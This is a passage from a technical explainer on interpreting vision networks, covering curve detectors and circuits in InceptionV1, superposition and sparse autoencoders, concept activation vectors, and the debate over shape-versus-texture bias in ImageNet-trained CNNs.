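A simplified example with made-up weights shows how such a connection can encode the arrangement of parts. Suppose windows have a weight of 1 at the top and −1 at the bottom, and wheels have the opposite weights. A car with a window activation of 4 at the top and a wheel activation of 5 at the bottom gives 4 + 5 = 9. If the photograph is upside down, the same parts give −4 − 5 = −9, which ReLU turns into 0, so the unit doesn't respond.

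A circuit for dogs' heads spans four layers. One set of units responds to heads that face left and another to heads that face right, and the two sets inhibit each other. Later units take excitatory input from both and respond to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues were surprised that gradient descent found this solution, because a unit that responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout would have been simpler. As in the divide-and-conquer account, separate units handle separate cases and a later layer combines them, but the circuit does not show how this division arose during training.

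Unlike comparing activations, reading weights shows part of what causes a unit's response. A unit's pre-activation is a weighted sum of the activations below it, so a large positive weight from a wheel unit to a car unit helps cause the car unit's response. But the explanation depends on the lower units being labelled correctly. It also focuses on the largest weights and leaves many smaller ones unexplained. Some of the weights that Olah and colleagues display are products of the weights of two successive layers and ignore the ReLU between them.

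Olah and colleagues argue that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. In *Zoom In* they describe such a test of the dog-head circuit as future work, so the essay's case for the car and dog circuits rests on reading the weights rather than editing them.

The car circuit also makes ablation results harder to interpret. The next layer has no comparable unit for cars alone. The network spreads the car feature over several units that seem mainly to detect dogs, so removing one of them could affect the recognition of both cars and dogs.

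### The evidence for curve detectors

Researchers have assembled a more complete case for curve detectors than for any other units. These units are in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1, and respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each one responds most strongly to a different orientation.

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found that unit 379 was responding to the curved edges in images. To see which part of an image was responsible, they multiplied the activations in the previous layer by the weights that lead to the unit, and visualised the result. Many of the images that excite the unit most are of clocks, so a few top patches alone might suggest a clock detector.

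To test the unit across its whole range of activations, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and images without a curve, without seeing how strongly each had activated the unit. The strongest activations came almost entirely from curves, while curves in opposing orientations gave the most negative pre-activations.

However, the unit is active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and many of the weak cases contain no obvious curve. Cammarata and colleagues therefore weighted each case by its activation, assuming that stronger activations affect later layers more. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the unit's output. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and noise, and the visualisations did reveal faint curves in many images that Cammarata had classed as having none. But they had also proposed the curve-detector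 label themselves, and one of them did all the sorting. The 55% is better evidence that the unit mainly detects curves than that it detects only curves.

Artificial images allow better control, because the experimenter can change one property at a time:

- **Orientation.** When the researchers rotated an image, the response of one curve unit faded as that of the next increased. The units together cover nearly all orientations.
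- **Appearance.** Simple drawings of curves raised the activation by up to 24 standard deviations above its average. Changes in colour or brightness, or filling in the shape, made little difference.
- **Other shapes.** Angles excited the units less than curves did, and the response grew as the researchers rounded the corners. Straight edges in the right orientation caused a partial response.
- **Small changes.** Some barely visible changes in orientation or curvature altered the activation drastically, so the units are less reliable than their typical responses suggest.

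The weights also provide evidence about how the curve units work and how the network uses them. Smaller curve detectors in the previous layer excite each curve unit. They are arranged along the curve so that each detects a short piece of it. Detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit the unit. In the next layer, units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curved surfaces take input from the curve units in the expected way.

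Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, then tested this explanation by rebuilding the detectors without training, setting the weights by hand to follow the algorithm they had inferred from InceptionV1. The hand-made units responded similarly to the learned ones on drawn curves of many radii and orientations. The responses should not have matched if the researchers had misunderstood the main connections.

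The match shows that the proposed algorithm is sufficient to produce the responses. It does not prove that the learned units contain nothing else, because the comparison used only artificial curves and the match was approximate. Measuring how much the network's classifications depend on curves would require changing the units inside the network and checking its answers. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later extended the search from units to features found with sparse autoencoders.

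### How much of a unit's effect comes from its strongest responses

Most labels describe only what excites a unit strongly. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much of a unit's effect on the network comes from those strong responses. They removed every channel of a ResNet-50, one at a time, and recorded how each removal changed the result for each image in ImageNet's validation set.

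For each image, the impact I(x) combines the change in accuracy with the change in loss. Oikarinen and Weng then ranked the images by the channel's average activation and calculated the share of the total impact that came from the top of the ranking:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{x\ \text{in top images}} |I(x)|}{\sum_{\text{all } x} |I(x)|}$$

If every image mattered equally, the top 10% would account for 10% of the impact. The average results were:

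| Images with the highest activation | First layer | Last block of layers | All channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| top 0.2% (100 images) | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| top 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| top 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| top 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

The images that excite a channel most matter more than average, especially in the last layers, but they are so few that most of the effect comes from other images. By this measure, a label based on 100 images, even if correct, describes about 1.5% of what a typical channel does.

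The measure counts every change, whether the channel helped or harmed the classification. Some of the impact at low activations may therefore come from small, unsystematic disturbances rather than a second function of the channel. An image may also rank low by average activation if the channel responds strongly in only one small area. Even so, the result is a serious problem for anyone who treats a label based on a unit's top-activating images as a full account of that unit.

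Channel 136 in the last block responds most strongly to snow and skiing, but at lower activations it responds to dogs and similar animals. Channel 140 is more consistent. It responds to birds throughout most of its activation range, though the kind of bird varies with the activation level.

Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a unit by a weighted sum of concepts, such as a large weight for snow and a smaller one for dogs. They test a description by using it to predict the unit's activation for new images, then replacing the real activations in the network with the predictions. This test is unusually strict because the description has to be good enough for the network to run on its predictions. A description scores 1 if the loss on each image stays the same, and 0 if the predictions do no better than the unit's average activation. Weighted sums scored more than three times as high as descriptions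 from earlier methods, including Network Dissection.

### Finding circuits automatically

Olah and colleagues traced their circuits by hand, which takes too long for a whole network. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, automated the tracing for a given image with a combination of ablation and top images:

1. Find units that respond to the image more strongly than to about 99% of other images. Each one is the start of a possible circuit.
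2. Switch off that unit and measure how far the activation of each unit in the next layer falls.
3. Keep the units whose activation falls sharply and whose top images overlap enough with those of the starting unit.
4. Repeat from the units that remain, until there are no more connections to add.

The method found 17 circuits in a ResNet-50 for a photograph of a scoreboard, including ones that Kwon and colleagues describe as sky, flags and a clock. It found 11 for a window screen. Kwon and colleagues also applied the method to VGG and MobileNet networks and to a vision transformer.

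Step 2 intervenes on the network, but it measures the effect of one unit on another, not on the network's output. The circuits look coherent partly because step 3 discards strong connections between units with unrelated top images. Kwon and colleagues discard these connections because they are hard to interpret, but they still affect the computation. The method also ignores cases in which switching off one unit raises the activation of another, so it would miss inhibition like that between the units for left-facing and right-facing dog heads.

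Researchers have also removed connections instead of units. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, a conference abstract, reports that a median of 5% of a network's connections was enough to keep 85% of an output unit's performance on its category. Performance rose at first as connections were removed, perhaps because some of them belonged to competing pathways. The circuits for some pairs of categories had almost no connections in common, but others overlapped almost completely, so a small circuit can be sufficient for one category and still share its connections with another.

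### Which units pass the functional test

The bed and waterfall units meet Freiesleben's criterion of a functional role to a considerable degree, since removing them mainly harms recognition of classes that involve their concepts. So does a wheel unit in the AlexNet trained on ImageNet, because wheels are important in the three classes harmed most by its removal.

These examples were selected, but Zhou, Sun and colleagues also tested how well labels predict function across a whole layer. They trained a simple classifier to use a unit's match with each labelled concept to predict which of the 365 classes removing the unit would harm most. On units from two networks it had not seen, the classifier was right 38.7% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing, so the labels contain some information about function. Predictions based on which classes excite a unit were almost as accurate,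 at 38.1%, so this test does not show that concepts reveal more about function than classes do.

Units that match a concept well also tend to be important to many classes. Bau, Zhu and colleagues found that units among the four most important for several scenes had higher IoU scores than units important to one scene or none. This makes sense if concepts such as trees and snow are useful because many scenes share them. The finding also means the units that pass the test most clearly are not typical of their layer.

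There is good evidence of a different kind that curve detectors are concept-like features, since researchers know how the network computes them and which later units use them. The image generator's tree and door units qualify as groups. None of the experiments shows that a single unit is the network's only representation of a concept. Without its bed unit, AlexNet still recognised most of the bedrooms it had recognised before, so the unit is best understood as one of several that AlexNet uses to recognise bedrooms.

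## Evidence that concepts are spread over several units

A network may use several units for one concept because it has fewer units than concepts to represent. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 256 units, while Broden, the image dataset used in Network Dissection, covers 1,197 concepts and leaves out many others. A concept also doesn't need its own unit, because the next layer can use a direction across several units as easily as a single unit.

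### Polysemantic units and superposition

Unit 55 in mixed4e, the InceptionV1 unit that responds to both cats and cars, is the standard example of a polysemantic unit. Its optimised images contain a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and the shiny fronts of cars, each as a distinct thing, so Olah and colleagues reject the explanation that the unit detects some subtle property shared by cats and cars. They add that such units make circuits hard to read, because if two units with five meanings each are connected, the weights between them stand for 25 possible connections.

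*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies one possible reason that concepts are spread over several units. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction, without keeping all the directions at right angles. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Because the directions are not all perpendicular, features interfere with each other, so when one is active, others appear slightly active too.

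They trained small networks to compress a list of feature values xᵢ into fewer hidden values h, and then to recover the list:

$$h = \sum_i x_i W_i, \qquad x'_j = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_j \cdot h + b_j)$$

Here Wᵢ is the direction of feature i, and bⱼ is a bias. Take three features (wheel, dog and lamp), two hidden values and no biases, and place the directions 120 degrees apart:

$$W_{\text{wheel}} = (1,\ 0), \quad W_{\text{dog}} = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad W_{\text{lamp}} = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

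| Features present | Hidden values | Before ReLU (wheel, dog, lamp) | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| wheel | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| wheel and dog | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A wheel alone is recovered perfectly because ReLU removes the negative interference. When two features occur together, each is recovered at half strength, and three cancel out completely. Superposition therefore works only if the features are sparse, meaning that few of them occur together. This is plausible for photographs, since most positions in an image contain neither a wheel nor a dog's head.

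A network with two hidden values, trained on dense data with five features, stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four features in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

In the worked case, the first hidden value is polysemantic because it rises for wheels and falls for dogs and lamps. However, polysemanticity differs from superposition, as the title of the Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* indicates. A layer with two units and two features can mix both features in both units even though it has room to keep them apart, so polysemantic units alone do not prove superposition. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results carry over to real networks. They chose the features and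 their sparsity themselves, and their hidden values could be negative, unlike the output of a ReLU.

### Fitting a combination of units to a concept

Fong and Vedaldi, in *Net2Vec* (2018), measured how much better several units match a labelled concept than the best single unit does. They worked mainly with AlexNet trained on ImageNet, and used Broden's labels. For each concept, they trained a set of weights as follows:

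1. For every unit k, mark the positions where its activation Aₖ exceeds a threshold Tₖ, set as in Network Dissection.
2. Give each unit a weight wₖ. At each position, add up the weights of the units marked there.
3. Pass the sum through the sigmoid function σ, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and predict the concept wherever the result is above 0.5.
4. Adjust the weights by gradient descent until the predictions match the labelled pixels as well as possible. The network itself stays fixed.

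In symbols, the prediction for image x is

$$M(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\,[A_k(x) > T_k]\Big)$$

where the bracket is 1 if the unit exceeds its threshold and 0 if not. Because σ(0) = 0.5, the method marks the concept wherever the weights add up to more than zero. Suppose that for "dog" a snout unit has a weight of 2, a fur unit 1 and a grass unit −1.5. Fur and grass alone give −0.5, so the method predicts no dog. A snout raises the sum to 1.5, and it predicts a dog.

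Fong and Vedaldi trained a second set of weights to decide only whether an image contains the concept, using each unit's average activation. They then tested the combinations and the best single units on images that they had not used for training. The table gives the share of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best unit:

| Layer | Marking the concept's pixels | Deciding whether it is present |
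|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| 2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| 3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| 4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| 5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

The combinations failed mostly on concepts with few training examples and on objects that filled less than 1% of the image. Fong and Vedaldi reported an average improvement of two to four times for networks trained on labels, and five to six times for self-supervised networks. In layer 5, performance at marking pixels peaked with about 8 units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Deciding whether a concept was present took about 50 units for most kinds of concept, but only 15 for scenes.

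Many concepts also share units with other concepts. In layer 1, about 15% of the units were each the best match for at least 20 concepts. A shared unit is not necessarily polysemantic. For example, unit 66 in layer 5 responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, which look alike.

A weighted combination of units includes every single unit as a special case, so it should do at least as well as any single unit on the images used to fit it. Its success on new images is good evidence that information about most concepts is spread over several units. But Fong and Vedaldi fitted the weights to people's labels and did not test what information the later layers use, so this success is not evidence that the network uses the same combination.

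### Clusters of activity

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, looked for patterns across units without using labels for parts. They took a VGG network trained on ImageNet, showed it cropped photographs of one kind of vehicle, such as cars, and recorded the activations of all the units in a layer at many positions. They treated the activations at each position as a vector, scaled the vectors to the same length, and grouped them with K-means, which alternates between assigning each vector to the nearest cluster centre and moving each centre to the average of its vectors. They call the resulting clusters "visual concepts".

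By their rough estimate, the patches in a cluster looked alike for about 70% of clusters, whereas the patches that excite a unit looked alike for only about 30% of units. They then used each cluster as a detector, which responds when the activations at a position are close enough to its centre. These are the average precisions for labelled vehicle parts, using the best unit or cluster for each part:

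| Vehicle | Best single unit | Best cluster |
|---|---|---|
| car | 36% | 53% |
| aeroplane | 28% | 37% |
| bicycle | 75% | 83% |
| motorbike | 53% | 67% |
| bus | 43% | 53% |
| train | 23% | 39% |

Each vehicle had fewer clusters than the layer has units, so the clusters' better results did not come from having more chances to match a part. But Wang and colleagues made separate clusters for each vehicle, while the same units were used for all of ImageNet's classes. The result also depends on the scaling step. In a separate test on cars, average precision fell from 48% to 35% without scaling, below the 38% for single units. This suggests that the relative strengths of the units' responses matter more than their overall strength.

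Many clusters responded to two or three parts that look similar, such as a car's side and front windows, and others responded to sky or railway tracks, so a cluster does not always correspond to one named part.

### Concept activation vectors

Net2Vec requires many labelled pixels, and a cluster may match no concept that interests the researcher. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced concept activation vectors, which require only a set of example images. To test whether stripes matter to a network's recognition of zebras:

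1. Collect images with stripes and a set of random images.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. Its weights form a direction, v, that points from the random images towards the striped ones. This is the concept activation vector.
4. For each photograph of a zebra, calculate how fast the zebra score would rise if the activations moved slightly along v.
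5. Report the share of zebra photographs for which the score would rise.
6. Repeat with other random images, and discard the result if it is no more consistent than results for random directions.

The quantity in step 4 is the dot product of v with the gradient of the class score:

$$S = v \cdot \nabla_{\varphi}\,\text{score}$$

Here φ stands for the layer's activations. With v = (0.6, 0.8) and a gradient of (2, −1), S is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score. This brings the method closer than Net2Vec to Freiesleben's functional criterion, although taking a small step along a direction differs from removing the concept.

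The example images can share more than the intended concept. If most of the striped images show cloth, the classifier can separate them from the random images partly by detecting cloth, and v will point partly towards cloth. A high result for "sofa" might then have little to do with stripes. Step 6 does not prevent this, because every repetition uses the same striped images. Replacing the random images with pictures of plain cloth is a better safeguard, because stripes are then the main difference between the sets, but it works only for shared properties that the researcher has noticed.

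### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train on the activations of the network they want to study. It can find many directions at once, even more than the layer has units, without labels or example images.

Let φ be the activations of all the units in a layer at one position. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, computes a strength fᵢ for each feature by applying ReLU to a weighted sum of φ. The decoder then rebuilds the activations from these strengths:

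$$\hat{\varphi} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, with its length fixed at 1, and b is a constant. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to lower

$$L = \lVert \varphi - \hat{\varphi} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero at any one position. λ sets the balance between the two terms. A variant called TopK keeps the k strongest features and sets the others to zero.

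The example of three features in two dimensions shows how the penalty can help find features in superposition. A dog gives the hidden values (−0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder that has learned the dog direction can rebuild these values with a single strength of 1. One that has only directions along the two axes needs strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, which total 1.37 and incur a larger penalty.

The output is a "dictionary" of directions and the strength of every feature at every position. The features have no names, so researchers still have to interpret them using visualisations and the images that activate them most strongly. These methods have the same problems here as they do for units.

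#### Curve detectors that no single unit showed

Liv Gorton applied this method to five early layers of InceptionV1 in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*. The autoencoders had two to eight times as many features as input units. Gorton inspected images from ten levels of each feature's activation, not just the highest. She also tested the curve features with drawn curves, as Cammarata and colleagues had done for the units.

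Some of the curve features closely matched the known units. Others responded to orientations between those of the known units, where no single unit had seemed to detect curves. Researchers had not found these features even in the most thorough study of units in any network.

The autoencoder also split some units into parts. Unit 359 in mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations. It contributed mainly to three features: one for each orientation and one for both. When Gorton raised λ, the double-curve feature weakened and the single-curve features grew stronger. Gorton suspected that the double-curve feature was a failure of the autoencoder. The experiment supports this, but it also shows that the features found depend partly on λ, which the researcher chooses.

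Gorton calls the study a very early report based on examples, so it does not show how common such cases are. Features can also extend beyond the units examined. Gorton at first studied only one of the parallel branches in mixed3b, the one with 5 by 5 filters. None of the features from a later autoencoder for the whole layer lay entirely in that branch, though curve detectors were among the most concentrated there. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) also reports examples of superposition across layers.

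### Whether the method creates the structure it finds

K-means returns clusters and a sparse autoencoder returns sparse features whatever the data, so neat results could reflect the method or the photographs more than what the network has learned.

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) compared the 256 units of an early layer in a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 with 256 directions found by K-means. They scored each unit or direction by the average similarity between the five images that excited it most, using a computed measure of similarity that agreed moderately well with human choices for early layers. The K-means directions scored higher than the units. They were also easier to predict from examples when the images came from the middle of the activation range, so their advantage was not limited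 to extreme responses.

But when Klindt and colleagues repeated the comparison on untrained networks, directions again scored higher than units. Clustering groups images that activate the layer in similar ways, and even random filters give similar activations for similar images, so a higher score is weak evidence that training has stored concepts in those directions. Gorton's curve features have better support because drawn curves test a specific prediction about what each feature detects.

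#### Whether the features return in a second training run

If the features belong to the network, two autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting weights should find mostly the same ones. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) tested this on DINOv2, a vision transformer rather than a convolutional network. The researchers paired the directions from two runs to make the pairs as similar as possible, then averaged the pairs' cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. TopK autoencoders scored only 0.54, and autoencoders with the penalty described above scored 0.71.

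Fel and colleagues interpret a score of about 0.5 as meaning that roughly half the features survive and the rest are new, but the same average would result if every feature changed somewhat. To make the features more stable, they proposed archetypal autoencoders, in which every direction must be close to a weighted average of typical activations, and these scored 0.93.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, trace this improvement to something else. The archetypal autoencoders had begun every run with the same directions, so they agreed before training started. Brzozowski and Chung repeated the test on the same vision transformer, using photographs of rabbits, and measured the distance between runs, where 0 means identical directions:

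| Autoencoder (vision transformer) | Distance between runs |
|---|---|
| ordinary, random starting directions | 0.433 |
| archetypal, shared starting directions | 0.243 |
| ordinary, shared starting directions | 0.068 |

An ordinary autoencoder with the shared start was more stable than the archetypal one, which is strong evidence that the archetypal constraint was not responsible for the stability. When both kinds were given random starts in a language model, the runs grew more alike during training, but the ordinary autoencoders ended closer together (0.17) than the archetypal ones (0.35). The data therefore steer separate runs towards shared directions without making the runs identical. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), also on language models, finds a large stable set of features and an unstable set that longer training does not remove.

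Stability figures from transformers cannot be applied to InceptionV1. Fel and colleagues report a different test on a convolutional network, ResNet-50. They measured how closely the features found by autoencoders line up with the directions the network's final layer uses to score the classes, where 1 would be a perfect match. TopK autoencoders scored between 0.23 and 0.33, depending on the size of the dictionary, and the best archetypal autoencoders scored about 0.62. Different autoencoders can therefore describe the same convolutional network very differently, so a feature found by only one of them needs independent evidence.

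### Why units still match concepts better than random directions

These findings are compatible with the rotation test, in which AlexNet's units matched more concepts than random directions did. Fong and Vedaldi instead compared units with directions fitted to each concept. A unit can match a concept better than a random direction does but worse than the best combination of units does.

According to Elhage and colleagues, ReLU makes the units' own directions special, or "privileged", because it acts on each unit separately. This makes features more likely to line up with units than with other directions, but doesn't guarantee it, particularly if there are more features than units.

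The combinations found by Net2Vec fit this explanation. From layer 3 onwards, for about 80% of concepts, the units that matched the concept best on their own also tended to receive the largest positive weights. Suppose a concept's direction, with length 1, has a weight of 0.8 on one unit and small weights on 15 others. That unit's cosine similarity to the direction is 0.8. In a layer of 256 units, a random direction would typically have a similarity of about 0.06, and the best of 256 random directions would reach only about 0.2. A random rotation would therefore destroy the near-match, even though the unit was only part of the concept's representation.

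Some features may be represented almost entirely by a single unit. When Klindt and colleagues added pairs of units together, most pairs became harder to interpret. The units that were already clearest improved least from being paired, partly because they inevitably had less room to improve. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026), which studies artificial vision networks, treats superposition as an assumption that can be tested but not proved in general. It cites face-responsive cells in animal brains, which are strikingly similar across individuals and species, as a sign that some prominent features reliably get dedicated neurons.

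## Experiments that vary the training images and task

A unit or direction that matches dogs may respond to a dog's outline, to fur, or to anything else that often appears with the label "dog" in the training photographs. Because these cues occur together in ordinary photographs, researchers separate them by making images in which they conflict, or by training networks on images in which only some of them predict the label.

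### Shape against texture

In the usual account, a network assembles edges into parts and parts into objects, which implies that it recognises objects by shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether networks rely more on shape or on texture.

They first showed people and networks silhouettes and edge drawings, which have little or no texture. The networks did much worse than the people. But they had been trained only on photographs, so the unfamiliar style of the drawings could explain the difference. Geirhos and colleagues therefore made images that look more like photographs but contain conflicting evidence:

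1. They collected 160 photographs of objects and 48 images of textures, such as elephant skin or rows of bottles, from 16 categories. All four networks in the study classified every one of these images correctly.
2. They combined pairs of images by style transfer. This method adjusts an image until the activations it causes in a network resemble those of one picture, such as a cat, while their overall statistics resemble those of another, such as elephant skin.
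3. They showed the resulting 1,280 images to the networks and to people, who saw each image for 0.3 seconds and then chose one of the 16 categories.

An image with the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant has two defensible answers. ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%. Geirhos and colleagues summarised the answers as

$$\text{shape share} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

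where the two counts are the answers that match the shape and those that match the texture.

| Observer | Shape share |
|---|---|
| people | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The formula excludes answers that match neither cue. Such answers were common because many of the images were hard for both people and networks to recognise.

To test whether the training images cause this preference, Geirhos and colleagues restyled every ImageNet photograph to look like a randomly chosen painting. This preserved most of the shapes, but the textures no longer predicted the labels. A ResNet-50 trained on the stylised images had a shape share of 81%, compared with 22% for one trained on the original photographs. This is strong evidence that the preference for texture is not a fixed property of convolutional networks.

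Geirhos and colleagues also tested each network on the other kind of image. They measured top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the five the network scores highest. The network trained on stylised images scored 82.6% on ordinary photographs, while the one trained on photographs scored 16.4% on stylised images. Training a network on both kinds and then again on photographs gave slightly higher accuracy on photographs than training on photographs alone.

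### Classifying an image from small patches

A network may favour texture because it can classify most of ImageNet without seeing how the parts of an object fit together. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested this with BagNets. These are versions of ResNet-50 in which many 3 by 3 filters become 1 by 1, so that no unit can see more than a small square of the image. A BagNet scores each patch separately for every class and averages the results:

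$$\text{score}_c = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} s_c(\text{patch}_p)$$

Here P is the number of patches and s_c is the evidence for class c in one patch. The average does not depend on where the patches are. An image of five separate wheels, with no frame or saddle, would therefore give a BagNet more evidence for "bicycle" than a normal photograph of a bicycle.

Geirhos and colleagues trained BagNets on photographs and on stylised images, and tested each on the kind it had been trained on. These are the top-5 accuracies:

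| Largest area a unit can see | Photographs | Stylised images |
|---|---|---|
| 9 by 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| 17 by 17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| 33 by 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| ordinary ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |

Brendel and Bethge report slightly higher accuracies on photographs, including 87.6% for the largest patches. A patch of 33 by 33 pixels covers about 2% of an image 224 pixels wide, and patches of 17 by 17 were enough to match AlexNet. Accuracy fell steeply on stylised images, which shows that the patches had been informative largely because of their textures.

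Because BagNets only add up the patch scores, Brendel and Bethge could see exactly which patches supported each class. The networks often recognised the tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. Fingers are easy to name and useful for recognising a tench, although they are not part of the fish. The networks recognised grooms mainly by the boundary between suit and neck, and book jackets by the text on the cover.

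BagNets reach high accuracy using only local patches, but an ordinary network could still use the whole shape. Brendel and Bethge tested whether several standard networks do. When they scrambled images in a way that kept local textures but destroyed the overall shape, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. They also covered several regions of an image, first one at a time and then together. If a network treats the regions independently, the separate effects on the class score should add up to the combined effect. They nearly did for VGG-16 when the regions were more than about 30 pixels apart, but deeper and more accurate networks combined information from distant regions more.

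The evidence that ordinary networks work like BagNets is therefore good for VGG-16 and weaker for later designs. It also concerns local information in general, which includes small shapes as well as texture. For example, a patch of 33 by 33 pixels can contain a flamingo's beak.

### Challenges to the texture finding

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the images with conflicting cues exaggerated the difference between networks and people. The texture filled the background as well as the object, so there was more evidence for it. It also carried colours and pieces of outline from the original picture. People answered by clicking icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

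Their more basic objection is that a network's preference when two cues conflict differs from how much it needs each cue in an ordinary photograph. To measure this need, Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time. They cut images into a grid and shuffled the squares to disrupt shape, smoothed fine detail while keeping strong edges to reduce texture, and removed colour. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept:

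| Observer | Shape, 3 by 3 grid | Shape, 6 by 6 grid | Texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| people | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |

Burgert and colleagues concluded that these networks depend mainly on local shape, meaning the outlines of parts, and that better training reduces this dependence. However, the 6 by 6 shuffle also creates many artificial edges, which could hurt a network's performance for reasons unrelated to shape. They acknowledge this and add that some modern training methods alter images in similar ways, which may partly explain why the shuffle affected the newer networks less.

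A larger problem is that shuffling and smoothing may not do equal damage. If shuffling removes more of the information that distinguishes a cat from a car, accuracy will fall further even in a network that depends equally on shape and texture. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They described each image by a fixed set of simple measurements that did not come from a neural network, and calculated J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by a change to the images is then

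$$\mathrm{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{changed}}}{J_{\text{original}}}$$

For example, if blurring lowers J from 4 to 3, the damage is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues compared blurring, which reduces texture, with a smooth distortion of the image, which disrupts shape. At similar levels of damage, all five convolutional networks they tested kept less accuracy under blurring than under distortion, which reverses Burgert's conclusion.

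The correction addresses a real flaw, but the result depends on how well those simple measurements capture what distinguishes the categories. Jiang and colleagues also used different ways to weaken the cues. In Burgert's own checks, ordinary blurring removed more shape information than the edge-preserving filter did, so damaged outlines may explain some of the accuracy lost to blurring. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the methods, networks and images they tested.

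*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports problems with the shape share itself. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same share as one that recognises 80% and 20%, although the second is far better at both. People also often disagreed about which textures the original images contained.

Kim and colleagues built a new test with clearer examples of shape and texture, and scored a network by how highly it ranked the correct class among all its classes. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49 on this test, where 0.5 means no preference, compared with 0.77 on the original images. But they chose classes with especially recognisable shapes or textures, so the result may not hold for ImageNet's other classes.

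#### Whether a higher shape share means better use of shape

Training on stylised images might raise the shape share only by making texture less useful. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) measures the use of shape directly, using pairs of pictures that an image generator made from the same 16 square patches. For instance, the patches form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A network scores a point only if it recognises both pictures, so it cannot succeed by counting local textures.

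Training on stylised images greatly increased the shape share but had little or no effect on this score, so a network can rely less on texture without becoming much better at using the arrangement of an object's parts. BagNets scored close to chance, as expected if the test requires information about arrangement. The best of 86 networks were vision transformers trained by self-supervision or on images with text.

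Geirhos and colleagues' original finding still holds for the images they used. When shape and texture conflict, the older convolutional networks choose texture far more often than people do. Researchers still dispute how much these networks need texture to recognise ordinary photographs, and the answer changes with the method used to weaken each cue. The conflict test is still in use, but some researchers now interpret it more cautiously. *The Shape of Events* (2026), for example, reports a shift in preference towards shape but does not claim that the network depends less on texture.

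The influence of the training data is less disputed. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on different kinds of images. Those trained on everyday photographs depended most on shape, those trained on medical images were more sensitive to the loss of colour, and those trained on satellite and aerial images had the largest drop in performance when texture was reduced. The earlier comparisons with Network Dissection also found that the training task affects which detectors form.

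### Predictive features that people cannot see

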